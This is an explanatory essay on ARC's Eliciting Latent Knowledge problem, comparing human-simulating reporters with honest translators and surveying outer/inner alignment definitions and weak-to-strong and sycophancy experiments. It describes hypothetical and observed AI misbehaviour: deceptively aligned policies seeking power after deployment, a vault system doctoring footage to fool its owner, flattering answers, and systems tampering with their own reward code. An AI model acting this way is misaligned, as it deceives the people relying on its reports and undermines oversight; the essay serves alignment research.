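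Christiano came to the subject by considering the case in which gradient descent produces a competent consequentialist, a system that chooses its actions for their consequences. He looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows without creating the agent. But if the agent cared only about something simple in its own terms, such as what a sensor shows, people given its model of the world might be unable to use it or to tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous. The obvious obstacle was translating between the agent's concepts and human ones, and this became the main subject of the report.

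The human simulator and a deceptively aligned policy have equal loss, but for different reasons. The human simulator does well in training because the people it predicts were right about the training cases, whereas a deceptively aligned policy does well because good behavior in training serves its other goals. A penalty has to detect some difference in computation, and the two policies need not compute the same things, so a penalty that detects one may miss the other.

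A penalty on computation time, for example, could favor the human simulator if direct translation is slow, but count against a deceptively aligned policy, which has to do extra work to figure out what training rewards and whether training is still happening. A penalty for relying on the finished video might catch a simple simulator but miss a policy that correctly locates the diamond and then gives a false answer. So although the shared need for a regularizer is a reason to study the problems together, it gives little assurance that one regularizer would solve both. Christiano and colleagues claim only that their techniques would probably apply.

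They also write that every counterexample to ELK goes back to a situation in which a powerful AI system "deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity". If that system were the reporter, a model that predicts human answers would count as a schemer. The description fits the vault better. Its search selects doctoring the footage because an owner who sees a diamond will approve. If the owner were certain to approve anyway, doctoring the footage would gain nothing. The vault's predictor also represents the theft. The vault as a whole therefore meets Ward and colleagues' definition of a deceiver, even before anyone attaches a reporter to it.

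The simulator leaves this deception unreported. Once raters rely on its answers, the search again favors plans that fool people. A simulator with no goals can therefore contribute to a disaster that another part of the system deliberately causes. On this reading, the sentence about disempowerment explains why a bad reporter matters without attributing a motive to it.

### Learned optimizers

Elsewhere, Christiano and colleagues kept the problems apart. They wanted to ask about the outside world, such as whether a camera shows what is in the room, and contrasted such questions with claims about what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". They set aside several subjects, including the incentives of powerful optimizers and the definition of honesty.

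They hoped to use an honest reporter's answers to construct a good reward for training another AI system, but they also warned that this training could still produce a deceptively aligned policy that seeks power after deployment. The warning would make no sense if they had regarded the human simulator and the deceptively aligned policy as the same thing, because a solution for one would then have removed the other.

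"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two main difficulties for ELK. Ontology identification is the problem of matching a model's concepts to human ones when the model only performs inference. Learned optimization arises when the trained model itself learns or plans. The report leaves open whether ontology identification accounts for 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty, and it covers learned optimization in a separate appendix.

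In a broad sense, a predictor already optimizes when it searches for the best explanation of a video. The appendix covers the narrower case in which optimization inside the model creates a new ELK problem. Ordinary reasoning does not create one, because if a predictor draws logical conclusions, the reporter can in principle learn what its internal statements mean and translate them, as it would the nodes of a Bayes net.

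In one case in the appendix, the predictor contains a learner. Suppose a thief wheels an unfamiliar machine into the vault, and the predictor trains a small model to simulate the machine quickly. That inner model may represent that the machine has cut through the glass, using concepts the predictor formed only a moment ago. A reporter trained in advance can't translate those concepts. It would have to train an inner reporter for the new model, and another each time the predictor built a new one.

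The human simulator can return at this level. The outer reporter should learn to solve ELK for the inner model, but it might instead learn to train an inner reporter that answers as a person would. Christiano and colleagues call this the meta-human-simulator. They point out that people are doing a lot of research to avoid simply training on human answers, and that a model that aims only for a low loss has no reason to make the same effort.

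They suggest three responses. People could use imitative generalization to locate the inner learner, apply ELK to it themselves, and train the outer reporter on the results. They could ask for a certificate, meaning evidence that an answer came from a good procedure, such as the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well. Or they could do nothing and hope that the outer penalty also affects the inner reporter. They doubt this would happen with the penalty for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation, because finding an inner reporter takes far more computation than using one to answer a question.

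In the other recursive case, the predictor is a planner that uses an inner model of the world to choose steps that will lower its loss. Christiano and colleagues imagine that it has a scratchpad, like pen and paper, and plans which calculations to do there before forecasting the video. The knowledge people want may be in the inner model, but it may also be in whatever algorithm the planner runs on the scratchpad, which would split one ELK problem into two smaller ones.

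Imitative generalization might help by giving people the inner model directly. The planner contains both that model and a method for using it, so the model alone should be simpler to learn, and people with AI assistance might use it just as well. Gradient descent would then train the inner model itself, and people could apply ELK to it in the ordinary way. A certificate might also work if producing one required the planner to solve ELK for its inner model.

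They were skeptical about doing nothing in this case because a powerful planner could probably tell whether a question could have appeared in training. If it reasons about how to get a low loss, it may behave quite differently on questions that could not have. This resembles deceptive alignment, since good behavior depends on whether the question could have appeared in training. But the overlap is partial even here, because the planner's goal is still a low loss. The appendix does not describe a system that protects a different goal through training.

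Christiano and colleagues put these cases off because they are recursive. Getting the inner learner to use ELK requires knowing what using ELK would consist of, and nobody yet had a solution for the base case, a predictor that only performs inference. Researchers could work on the base case without thinking about the recursion, but they could hardly work on the recursion without first solving the base case. Once they had solved it, learned optimization might be straightforward, or it might contain most of the difficulty.

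This is a sensible order of work, but they did not think it separated the two difficulties cleanly. They described them as genres of counterexample and doubted that anyone could safely assume one was solved while studying the other. In a footnote, they suggested that their techniques may be close to solving ontology identification, and that most of the remaining trouble comes from learned optimization. A reporter that looks for shortcuts around a penalty is already a kind of optimizer.

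ARC was less tentative about practice. It thought its emergency plan of training many different reporters might well work for ontology identification, but it expected the same methods to "almost certainly break down" for large models that implement learned optimization. That difference would be hard to explain if ARC had simply treated the simulator as a stand-in for every kind of deceiver.

### Hubinger's two embeddings

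Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term "deceptive alignment" in 2019, worked with Christiano on his early proposal for training honest answers. Hubinger's July 2021 reply, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, compares an honest model and a dishonest one that are identical until the last step. Both form a picture of the world and deduce statements from it. An "honest embedding" then translates the question into the model's internal language and reports what the model has deduced about it. A "mimicry embedding" instead looks for a deduction about what a human would say when asked that question, and outputs that answer. It can treat the question as a string of characters, without understanding it.

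In Christiano's example of Alice, the mimicking model withholds knowledge more clearly than ARC's later human simulator does, because the mimicking model's last step searches a set of deductions that includes the blackmail. But as the model is defined, it has no use for the false impression it creates.

Hubinger treated the choice between the honest and dishonest models as a question about priors, meaning how probable each model is before any training data is seen. A defender proposes a prior that favors the honest model, and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that the same prior favors more. Christiano's remedy saved bits by accepting only accounts of human behavior on which the two embeddings agree.

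The attacker can put such a condition to a different use, in a dishonest model that requires its picture of the world to predict one part of each training example from the rest. This also saves bits, because it rules out most wrong pictures. The honest model can add the same condition, but the two conditions may rule out many of the same possibilities, since both constrain how people use language. Agreement between the embeddings would then save fewer bits than honest translation requires.

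Hubinger tried to repair this by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, except on questions that people could not understand. The exception created what he called the "rocks for brains" problem. An account in which people understand nothing meets the condition automatically. Because such a simple account can meet it, the condition rules out very little and so saves very few bits.

In Christiano's illustration, the condition had to save 10,000 bits to bring the honest model down to N + 1,000, level with the dishonest one. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe people who understand nothing. Then at least one in 2^500 accounts meets the condition, so it can save at most 500 bits, and the honest model still takes about N + 10,500. Hubinger considered the problem "basically fatal" to this version of the proposal.

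The dishonest model is favored here because it is shorter to describe. This explanation doesn't require the model to foresee training or want anything from the people it answers. Hubinger also described a case closer to imitated error. If the model's account of people includes a biased way of connecting words to facts, the shortest honest embedding may copy that connection, including its mistakes. It would then behave like the mimicry embedding, although the designers meant it to translate.

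### "Am I tricking you?"

Asking a system whether it is honest would not reveal which kind of false answer it gives. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical language model that has learned to say whatever the questioner is most likely to believe. Asked whether it is now completely honest, it says yes, because that is what the questioner believes. A strategic deceiver would also say yes, for a different reason.

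Ramana Kumar proposed a more careful version in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. He wanted to add an output for the question "Am I tricking you?" and train it with experiments. A second component would propose a test that the owner could understand and carry out, and this component would score well if the owner confidently expected the wrong result. A good enough test would show that something was wrong.

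Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, objected that a system with far better knowledge can always find such a test. It might know that a certain mixture of 1,000 chemicals will produce self-replicating assemblies of proteins, while the owner expects nothing to happen. The owner's surprise would come from not knowing the chemistry and would not show that anyone had touched the diamond. Another objection was that the proposed experiment could itself tamper with the room, and the owner would then be right to conclude that the room had been tampered with. Kumar agreed that his proposal did not distinguish "Was I tricking you?" from "Can I trick you after the fact?"

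Both objections come from measuring deception by how wrong the owner is. The owner can be equally wrong because the system lacks the correct information, because it has the information but doesn't use it to answer, or because it chooses answers to mislead the owner.

Readers in the same discussion used the word differently. A participant in ARC's contest called the human simulator "a dishonest agent". Another thanked ARC for showing how alignment could be hard "besides deception". In this reader's example, designers care only about happiness and have somehow solved deception, but their AI system might still work to make the world look happier than it is.

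The contest participant was right that the simulator is dishonest, if honesty means reporting what the system represents as true, as Friedl and colleagues define it. ARC's argument establishes that this kind of dishonesty is possible. The other reader was right that it does not require a scheming reporter, so evidence that current models never scheme would not refute ARC's argument. Nor would evidence that some models scheme show that they had become human simulators.

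## Whether the argument blurred outer and inner alignment

Christiano and colleagues thought a worst-case solution to ELK would fit into a plan for fully solving outer alignment, and would probably "put a significant dent" in inner alignment too. Yet most of their report is about choosing between reporters with the same loss, which looks like an inner alignment problem. Their plan for outer alignment helps explain this focus.

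### From an honest reporter to a good reward

They illustrated the plan with an example they called silly. Suppose the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI systems is to have them bake cakes and score each cake from 1 to 10. One such system, Cakey, eventually stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate all its cakes 10. ARC's basic concern about outer alignment is that rewarding actions that merely seem to have good consequences gives a system a reason to seek power in this way.

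The designers would therefore try to acquire Cakey's skills without training Cakey. They would use imitative generalization and AI assistants to search for instructions that let people bake equally delicious cakes. The best instructions might be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation", so ELK would have to connect the simulation to things people care about, such as whether anyone in it is alive. People could then score possible futures by whether humans stay safe, keep their options open and can decide later what they want. The designers would train a reward model to predict these scores, then use it to train a new system, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey. Christiano and colleagues believed that much of the plan's difficulty lay in ELK.

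In this plan, the reporter helps to produce the reward for another system, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey. If the reporter had perfect labels in training but learned to simulate people anyway, it failed to generalize, which is an inner alignment failure in its own training. But Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey's scores depend on the reporter's answers, so the same mistake causes an outer alignment failure by making that system's reward faulty. Christiano and colleagues don't put it this way, but it reconciles their two aims, since they wanted to correct the reporter's inductive bias in order to get a good objective for another system.

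Christiano and colleagues also quoted the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who wrote, "Outer alignment, as I think about it, is mostly the pointer problem." The pointers problem is to find what in the environment, or in another model of it, corresponds to the variables in an agent's own model. People's goals are about things such as diamonds and other people, and an objective has to refer to those things as they exist in the world or in the AI system's model. Christiano and colleagues considered this essentially the same problem as ontology identification.

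On Wentworth's view, the vault's owner has an outer alignment problem before training starts. The owner wants an objective that refers to the diamond, but labels based on footage could just as well refer to footage that shows a diamond. Even if an objective refers to the right thing, though, the model may not learn to pursue that thing. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

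### Low stakes

Christiano had already tried to find a better division than outer and inner alignment. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he called the two terms useful intuitive handles that "don't carve the problem space cleanly enough" to be good research problems. He proposed dividing alignment into low-stakes decisions and the handling of catastrophes.

A situation is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much. In such a situation, people care only about a system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may behave badly on unfamiliar inputs, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up. The main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective, so this setting isolates roughly what people mean by outer alignment. Christiano could define low stakes precisely but did not yet know how to formulate the problem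 of catastrophes.

Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that a single decision can cost, and k the delay before training catches up with new data. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than

O(ρk√T)

where O means "up to a constant factor". If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the permitted loss is 100 over 10,000 decisions, or 1 percent, and 1,000 over a million decisions, or 0.1 percent. If one decision can cost everything, ρ is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Christiano argued that ordinary online training would meet this goal if the designers could compute the true utility of each decision. The underlying mathematical result covers only simple, convex loss functions, and he gave informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

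Suppose a vault holds many cheap diamonds and makes one decision about each. Plans that fool the camera lose 20 diamonds in every 10,000, and the labelers believe these diamonds are safe, so retraining on their labels only confirms the reporter's mistakes. The loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the permitted loss grows with the square root of that number. Both reach 500 diamonds at 250,000 decisions. After a million decisions, 2,000 diamonds are gone, twice the permitted loss.

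Retraining doesn't fix the human simulator even if the original labels were perfect, because people label the new cases incorrectly. Retraining does work in CoinRun, because the reward is still correct in new levels. Christiano's test therefore implies that the human simulator is mainly a problem with the objective.

Christiano had come close to saying so himself. He worried that if he assumed models generalize correctly from a good objective, he would overlook how they generalize from questions people can evaluate to questions people can't. He considered this a core issue that nobody could cleanly separate from the rest of outer alignment. ARC's placement of ELK was consistent with that position. He also warned that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

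### Two standards for one answer

The human simulator can be an outer or an inner alignment failure, depending on whether the training labels contained predictable mistakes and what standard its answers have to meet after training. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, doctored footage hides the theft, and the simulator says the diamond is safe.

| | Measured against the labels the evaluator would go on giving | Measured against the truth the designers wanted |
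|---|---|---|
| Predictable label errors in training | No failure | Misspecification |
| No label errors in training | No failure | Misgeneralization |

If the standard is what the labelers would say, the simulator does not fail in either case. The labelers would look at the footage and conclude that the diamond is safe, and the simulator gives the same answer. The objection to the training utility that Friedl and colleagues use comes from adopting this standard.

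Judged against the truth, the simulator's answer is wrong, but whether this is a failure of outer or inner alignment depends on the labels. In the example with 20 photographs, training rewarded the simulator for saying that a diamond was safe when it only looked safe. This is an outer alignment failure, because the simulator learned what the designers specified and they specified the wrong thing.

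With perfect labels, every diamond that people labeled "safe" was safe, so training never rewarded a false answer. The simulator misgeneralized when it answered questions about the doctored footage by predicting what people would say.

Even with label errors, "misspecification" may be only part of the explanation. A translator that answered honestly except when photographs were involved would have fit the same labels and still reported a thief who corrupted the camera's memory. A simulator fit the mistaken labels better than a fully honest translator did, but inductive bias determined whether training produced a general simulator or a translator with one exception.

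The table also shows that the training labels cover only particular cases, so someone has to decide how to extend them before judging an answer to a new question. In CoinRun this is easy, because the program that gives the reward still rewards the coin in new levels. In the vault, the labels came from people who were right about the easy cases. One can extend their labels by asking what the same people would say about doctored footage, or by asking what is true. Both extensions agree with every correct label in the training data.

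### An ambiguity older than ELK

The original 2019 definitions leave the same question open. Hubinger and colleagues described the inner problem as entirely internal to the machine learning system. But they defined both outer and inner alignment by comparison with the training objective, so nobody can judge either one on a new case without settling what that objective requires there.

Langosco and colleagues distinguished reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization, because an agent can misgeneralize even when the reward is perfectly specified. But they noted that misspecification produces similar failures when designers choose a proxy that works in training and fails elsewhere. Agreement with people who are right about easy cases is a proxy of this kind.

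Researchers were already arguing about the terms before ARC published its report in December 2021, so the report did not introduce the uncertainty, though it may have given people a harder case to classify. Hubinger wrote *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* in 2020 because he had seen a lot of confusion about how to define them. A June 2021 post that links to it discusses the same vocabulary.

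### Classifying the simulator

Later accounts divide failures in different ways, and their implications for the human simulator are inferences from their definitions.

Hubinger arranged his terms in a diagram in which solving the smaller problems is enough to solve the larger ones. Inner alignment leads to objective robustness, which means that the goal a model's behavior serves stays in line with its training objective in new situations. Objective robustness and outer alignment together produce a system that is trying to do what people want. Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that does best on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be trying to do what people want.

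Unlimited data would include thefts that nobody can detect. If the same people labeled them, the human simulator would do best, and the objective would not be outer aligned. If the labels were always true, the simulator would do badly on the new data, so it would lack objective robustness. Even that need not be an inner alignment failure in Hubinger's strict sense, which applies only when the trained model is itself an optimizer, because a simulator can work out what people would say without being one.

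In the comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Rohin Shah preferred to make fewer distinctions. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more data, computation and larger models, without a clear divide between keeping skills in new situations and keeping the right objective. His doubt matters for reporters that are neither pure translators nor pure simulators. If a reporter translates most concepts well and a few badly, people may be unable to tell whether it has the wrong objective or hasn't finished learning the right one.

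Richard Ngo gave several definitions of the outer-inner distinction in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) because he thought each was useful for a different purpose. Under the simplest, competent but undesirable behavior in a new environment is an outer failure if the original reward function would reward it and an inner failure if not. The simulator's false answer, which would please the labelers, is therefore an outer failure if the reward is their approval and an inner failure if the reward is for correct answers. Ngo recognized that the distinction blurs when the new environment is very different from training, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators.

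Ngo's second definition avoids the difficulty by classifying bad behavior by its cause. A failure is outer if incorrect rewards in training caused it, and inner if inductive biases did. A failure would be clearly outer if a few easily corrected examples had a large effect. The case of the 20 photographs might qualify, if correcting their labels would have produced the direct translator. With perfect labels there is nothing to correct, so the simulator is an inner failure. These results match the truth column of the table, although Ngo called the classification rough because rewards and biases both contribute to everything a model does.

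Ngo's preferred definition concerns goals that a model represents internally and uses to estimate the value of different outcomes. Under this definition, a model that has learned no such goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. That may well be true of a human simulator that copies fixed labels, since it can predict an answer without estimating the value of anything. The diamond's owner would still lose it, so the definition leaves out a failure that matters to ARC.

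Ngo also observed that whether a failure counts as outer or inner can depend on the designers' tools. Rewards usually depend only on what a model does, but researchers have proposed rewards that also depend on its internal activations. If these work, more failures will count as outer, because the designers could have prevented them by penalizing the right activations. Ngo considered this an advantage because it makes failures easier to identify and fix.

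ARC's penalties would have a similar effect on the human simulator. Without a penalty, a simulator trained on perfect labels is the product of inductive bias. Once the loss includes a penalty on the reporter's computation, the designers partly control that bias, and a penalty that favors the simulator is a badly chosen objective. The simulator may be identical in both cases.

Alex Turner objected to dividing alignment into outer and inner problems. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) summarized his argument in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). He criticized a strategy in which designers write a loss function that very accurately captures what they want, train an AI system with it, and get the system to care only about optimizing that objective. He argued that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty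 or an unnecessary assumption.

The direct translator supports part of Turner's case. When the labels are wrong on 20 photographs, it does slightly worse than the simulator because it does not copy the mistakes. It is the reporter the owner wants, even though it has not fully adopted the objective that the labels define. On Turner's view, it would make more sense to ask what the labels lead a reporter to compute than whether the loss is perfect or the reporter is faithful to it. But dropping the division between outer and inner alignment does not remove ARC's problem, because someone still has to explain why training would produce the translator.

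Shah and colleagues at DeepMind first defined the terms using three objectives, which were the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment, or specification gaming, is a difference between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization, is a difference between the design and revealed objectives. The simulator is therefore an outer failure if the vault's design objective is agreement with people, since that differs from the ideal objective, but an inner failure if the design objective is a correct answer, since the simulator's revealed objective differs from that.

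Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives definitions that are easier to apply because they refer to what the designers wanted, so nobody has to decide what the labelers would have said about later thefts. Specification gaming occurs when the specification is flawed, for example because the training data rewards something the designers do not want. Goal misgeneralization requires an unintended goal that fits the training data. The simulator would be a case of specification gaming because of the 20 photographs, but if the labels were perfect, it would be goal misgeneralization.

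The document also gives an example that combines a flawed training signal with generalization beyond it. AI systems trained in environments where they could exploit small flaws, for instance by telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. A reporter that learned to repeat people's mistakes about photographs, then repeated their mistakes about corrupted camera memory, would also combine the two.

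But even under these definitions, people can disagree about how to classify a failure when the labels are perfect. A set of correct answers to easy questions is underspecified because both reporters fit it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists underspecification as a possible cause of goal misgeneralization, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls it a frequent cause of goal misspecification. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also says the line between goal misgeneralization and reward hacking can be vague.

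*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests deciding in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. People expect training to stop a narrow AI system from kidnapping without any examples about it, but for a general system they may expect the reward function to cover it. In the vault example, the designers would have to decide whether the labels should cover thefts that no person can detect. If so, a set of easy questions is an incomplete specification. Otherwise, the training process is responsible for generalizing correctly from easy questions, and it has failed if the model learns the human simulator. Agreeing on this settles how to classify the failure, but it doesn't make it easier to label undetectable thefts or to get correct generalization.

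### Leaving deception out

Part of the complaint against ARC is that it blurred the distinction between outer and inner alignment by merging deception with the evaluators' blind spots. If that were right, the distinction should become clear in an example without deception.

Friedl and colleagues give a suitable example, a weather reporter. An AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and people ask it about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. Neither the system nor its developers can observe sunshine directly, but it affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it.

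Suppose the developers labeled only days when somebody outside could see the sky. Later they will have to judge from the measurements alone, and they tend to assume that a cold day was cloudy. On a cold, bright day, a system that simulates the developers says "cloudy", although its own model of the weather indicates sunshine. This answer is not a failure if the standard is what the developers would say, but it is misgeneralization if the standard is the weather. It would have been misspecification if the developers had guessed from the measurements when they labeled the training data. All four entries in the table are the same as before, even though this example has no thief, no doctored footage and no incentive to mislead anyone.

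Deception can also occur without the blind spot. A deceptively aligned vault could behave well throughout training, then open its doors to a thief in full view of the owner. The people who gave the training labels would call this a failure, and so would anyone judging by what the designers wanted. If the training labels were correct, it is an inner alignment failure under the definitions based on the training objective, even though the system schemed from the start.

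The ambiguity therefore comes from evaluators' inability to judge some new cases correctly, not from deception. When they can judge a case correctly, the labels they would give match the truth, so it makes no difference which of the two one uses to extend the training signal. When they can't, the labels differ from the truth, even if nothing in the system has a motive to deceive them.

Deception could also have confused readers. ARC expected its techniques to help against deceptive alignment, a standard example of an inner alignment problem, and a reader who thinks of the human simulator as a deceiver may classify it as an inner failure too. That reasoning is mistaken, but rejecting it does not settle how to classify a simulator trained on perfect labels.

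## Experiments that train on limited or mistaken labels

Experimenters can control whether a model's training labels contain predictable mistakes. They choose tasks whose right answers they know, then train the model on labels from an evaluator that is sometimes wrong or that judges only the easy cases. If the model answers wrongly, they can check whether it learned that answer from the labels or generalized badly from correct ones. They also need evidence that the model could have done better, because a wrong answer from a model that can't do the task is weak evidence about honesty. This evidence usually comes from a copy trained on true labels.

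### Telling a model who will judge it

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt, then describes a better evaluator when the model is used. One of its two experiments is about flattery. A user gives an answer to a sum of two one-digit numbers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, has to reply that the answer is correct or incorrect. About half the users' answers are wrong. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, a number s between 0.5 and 1.5.

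| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

The researchers trained some models with prompts that included the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage from 33 to 100. They trained others with no percentage or a random one. After training, they set the percentage to 0, which was not in any model's training prompts, and averaged the results over nine runs.

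| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No percentage | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random percentage | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| True percentage | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The untrained model's two figures add up to 100 percent, which suggests that it already accepted nearly every wrong answer. The models in the two comparison groups kept doing so because the reward favored neither honesty nor flattery. The average value of s is 1, so a model that doesn't know s gets the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it (leaving aside a bonus for varied replies, which shrank during training). This is closer to ARC's problem of two policies that score equally well, with the model's starting point as the inductive bias. The models neither copied errors nor extended correct labels badly.

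Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because the same model learned to use the percentage in six of the nine runs. In the other three it kept agreeing with the user, so the average combines two very different outcomes.

The percentage helped because part of the training rewarded honesty. Below about 67 percent, s is less than 1 and rejecting a wrong answer brings more reward, so at 0 percent the model only had to continue a trend. The SmartVault's owner may not have such a trend to train on, because even the best evaluator in training might be unable to detect an attack on the camera's memory. The researchers also used a test at 17 percent, which was in the held-out range, to choose which saved version of the model to keep, so the result at 0 percent was not a completely blind test.

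The other experiment shows copying more clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses to political prompts from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Its responses were strong when the prompt suited the position and weak when it didn't. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 examples, then gave it 1,350 new pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair taking opposite sides of an issue. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the fine-tuned model treated both sides equally.

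Before fine-tuning, Llama was even-handed on 82.0 percent of the pairs. This fell to 49.8 percent after fine-tuning without a description of the position, and to 49.4 percent with mismatched descriptions. When the model was trained with the right descriptions and then asked for an unbiased response, it was even-handed on 64.8 percent. The model had copied the slant in its training data, although its earlier score shows that it could do better, and naming the evaluator recovered a little under half of the loss. The researchers call these results directional because the grader and the writer are closely related models. An "unbiased" response also lies between positions that the model had seen, so it was easier to produce than the response of a judge who sees more than any judge in training.

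### True labels that a model does not believe

More accurate labels do not always produce more honest models. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained language models to give some false answers and then admit to them when questioned, to test whether the models would also become more honest about other things, such as hidden objectives.

One comparison used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. When the training data had the model admit an error wherever its answer was actually false, most of the improvement in honesty elsewhere disappeared. When the admissions were based on what the model believed, much of the improvement returned, but not all of it.

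Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", a true label requires it to admit to a mistake that it does not believe it made. Training on such labels plausibly teaches a model to predict its trainer's verdict instead of reporting its own belief, which would explain the result. Friedl and colleagues treat true answers as a proxy for honest ones only when the agent has enough information to identify the truth, and these questions broke that condition by design. Because the labels were correct and the model lacked the knowledge to match them, it was neither copying labeling errors nor generalizing badly in the way a human simulator does. The failure still limits what better-informed labelers can achieve. If they label an attack that the predictor missed, they too may be training the reporter to predict their verdicts.

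The researchers also trained models to give occasional false answers without the admissions that normally followed. The models' accuracy in admitting to those answers fell from 99 percent to 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The training data contained false answers but no false denials, so the models had extended the falsehoods to a question the data did not cover. Lack of ability can't explain the drop, since accuracy had been 99 percent.

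### Correct labels on easy questions

In ARC's starting proposal, people label only the cases they can judge. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn from labels for easy cases and methods that use no labels. For the first kind, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it on harder tasks, such as telling correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones.

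Harder versions of this test added a distraction unrelated to correctness. In one, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems were the same throughout, so weak mathematical ability can't explain the differences. The probe trained on number comparisons had correct labels, so a drop of this kind in its accuracy is a failure to generalize from them. The character's opinion is also a relevant distraction because a human simulator likewise answers according to what somebody thinks.

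On statements by politicians, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. This may be partly because the models didn't know which statements were accurate, since it is easier to recognize a statement's politics than to check its facts.

Training on easy labels sometimes generalized surprisingly well. The same kind of probe, trained only on number comparisons, ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 when it read the larger Llama 3.1 70B. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe example above a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing. With the 8B model, the probe scored 0.67, although another method reached 0.75. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so their results concern what probes and prompts can extract from a model. A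 model trained on the easy labels might behave differently.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, using only puzzles below a certain difficulty rating. The ratings reflect how well people do on each puzzle. With cutoffs between 800 and 1,300, the models often improved on puzzles rated as high as 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

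A model that gets worse at hard puzzles after training only on correct moves has generalized badly, and its earlier performance shows that lack of ability isn't the whole explanation. But nothing suggests that it was predicting what a weak player would do. It may just have learned to look for simple moves. Burns and colleagues found a related pattern in language tasks. They kept the number of examples fixed and all the labels correct, and accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into the training set.

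### Weak supervisors and strong students

The main experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses labels that contain mistakes. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted a present-day analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out what it could do with good supervision. Their measure is the share of the gap between the two that the student recovers:

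performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

In a test with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time. A newer model was right 64.2 percent of the time when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on true labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points, or 41.5 percent, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the model trained on true labels, while a model that copied every AlexNet mistake would have closed none of it.

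On 22 language tasks, even students with very weak supervisors recovered more than 20 percent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered over half. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and close to zero with the weakest supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, the task most like labeling AI behavior, where they usually recovered about 10 percent.

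The copies trained on true labels did better, so the students could have done better too. Burns and colleagues found several signs that part of the shortfall came from students copying their supervisors' mistakes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. Shared mistakes could just reflect hard questions, but the way accuracy changed during training also suggests copying. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once, so the student was losing accuracy by fitting the labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percent of the gap, but finding that point requires true labels.

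Burns and colleagues expected a student with unlimited data to copy its supervisor perfectly, and Theorem 5.1 implies the same for an agent that earns the highest possible reward. The students in their experiments saw limited data and were far from perfect copies. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

A change in the loss reduced the copying further. The training target becomes a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no:

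target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer

Suppose the supervisor labels an example "yes" (1), the student leans toward "no" (0), and α is 0.75, the final value for the largest students. The target is then 0.25, closer to the student's answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training on such targets raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The method works like the regularizers that ARC was looking for, but it reinforces the student's existing inclinations, so a reporter inclined to predict what people would answer would become more confident in those predictions.

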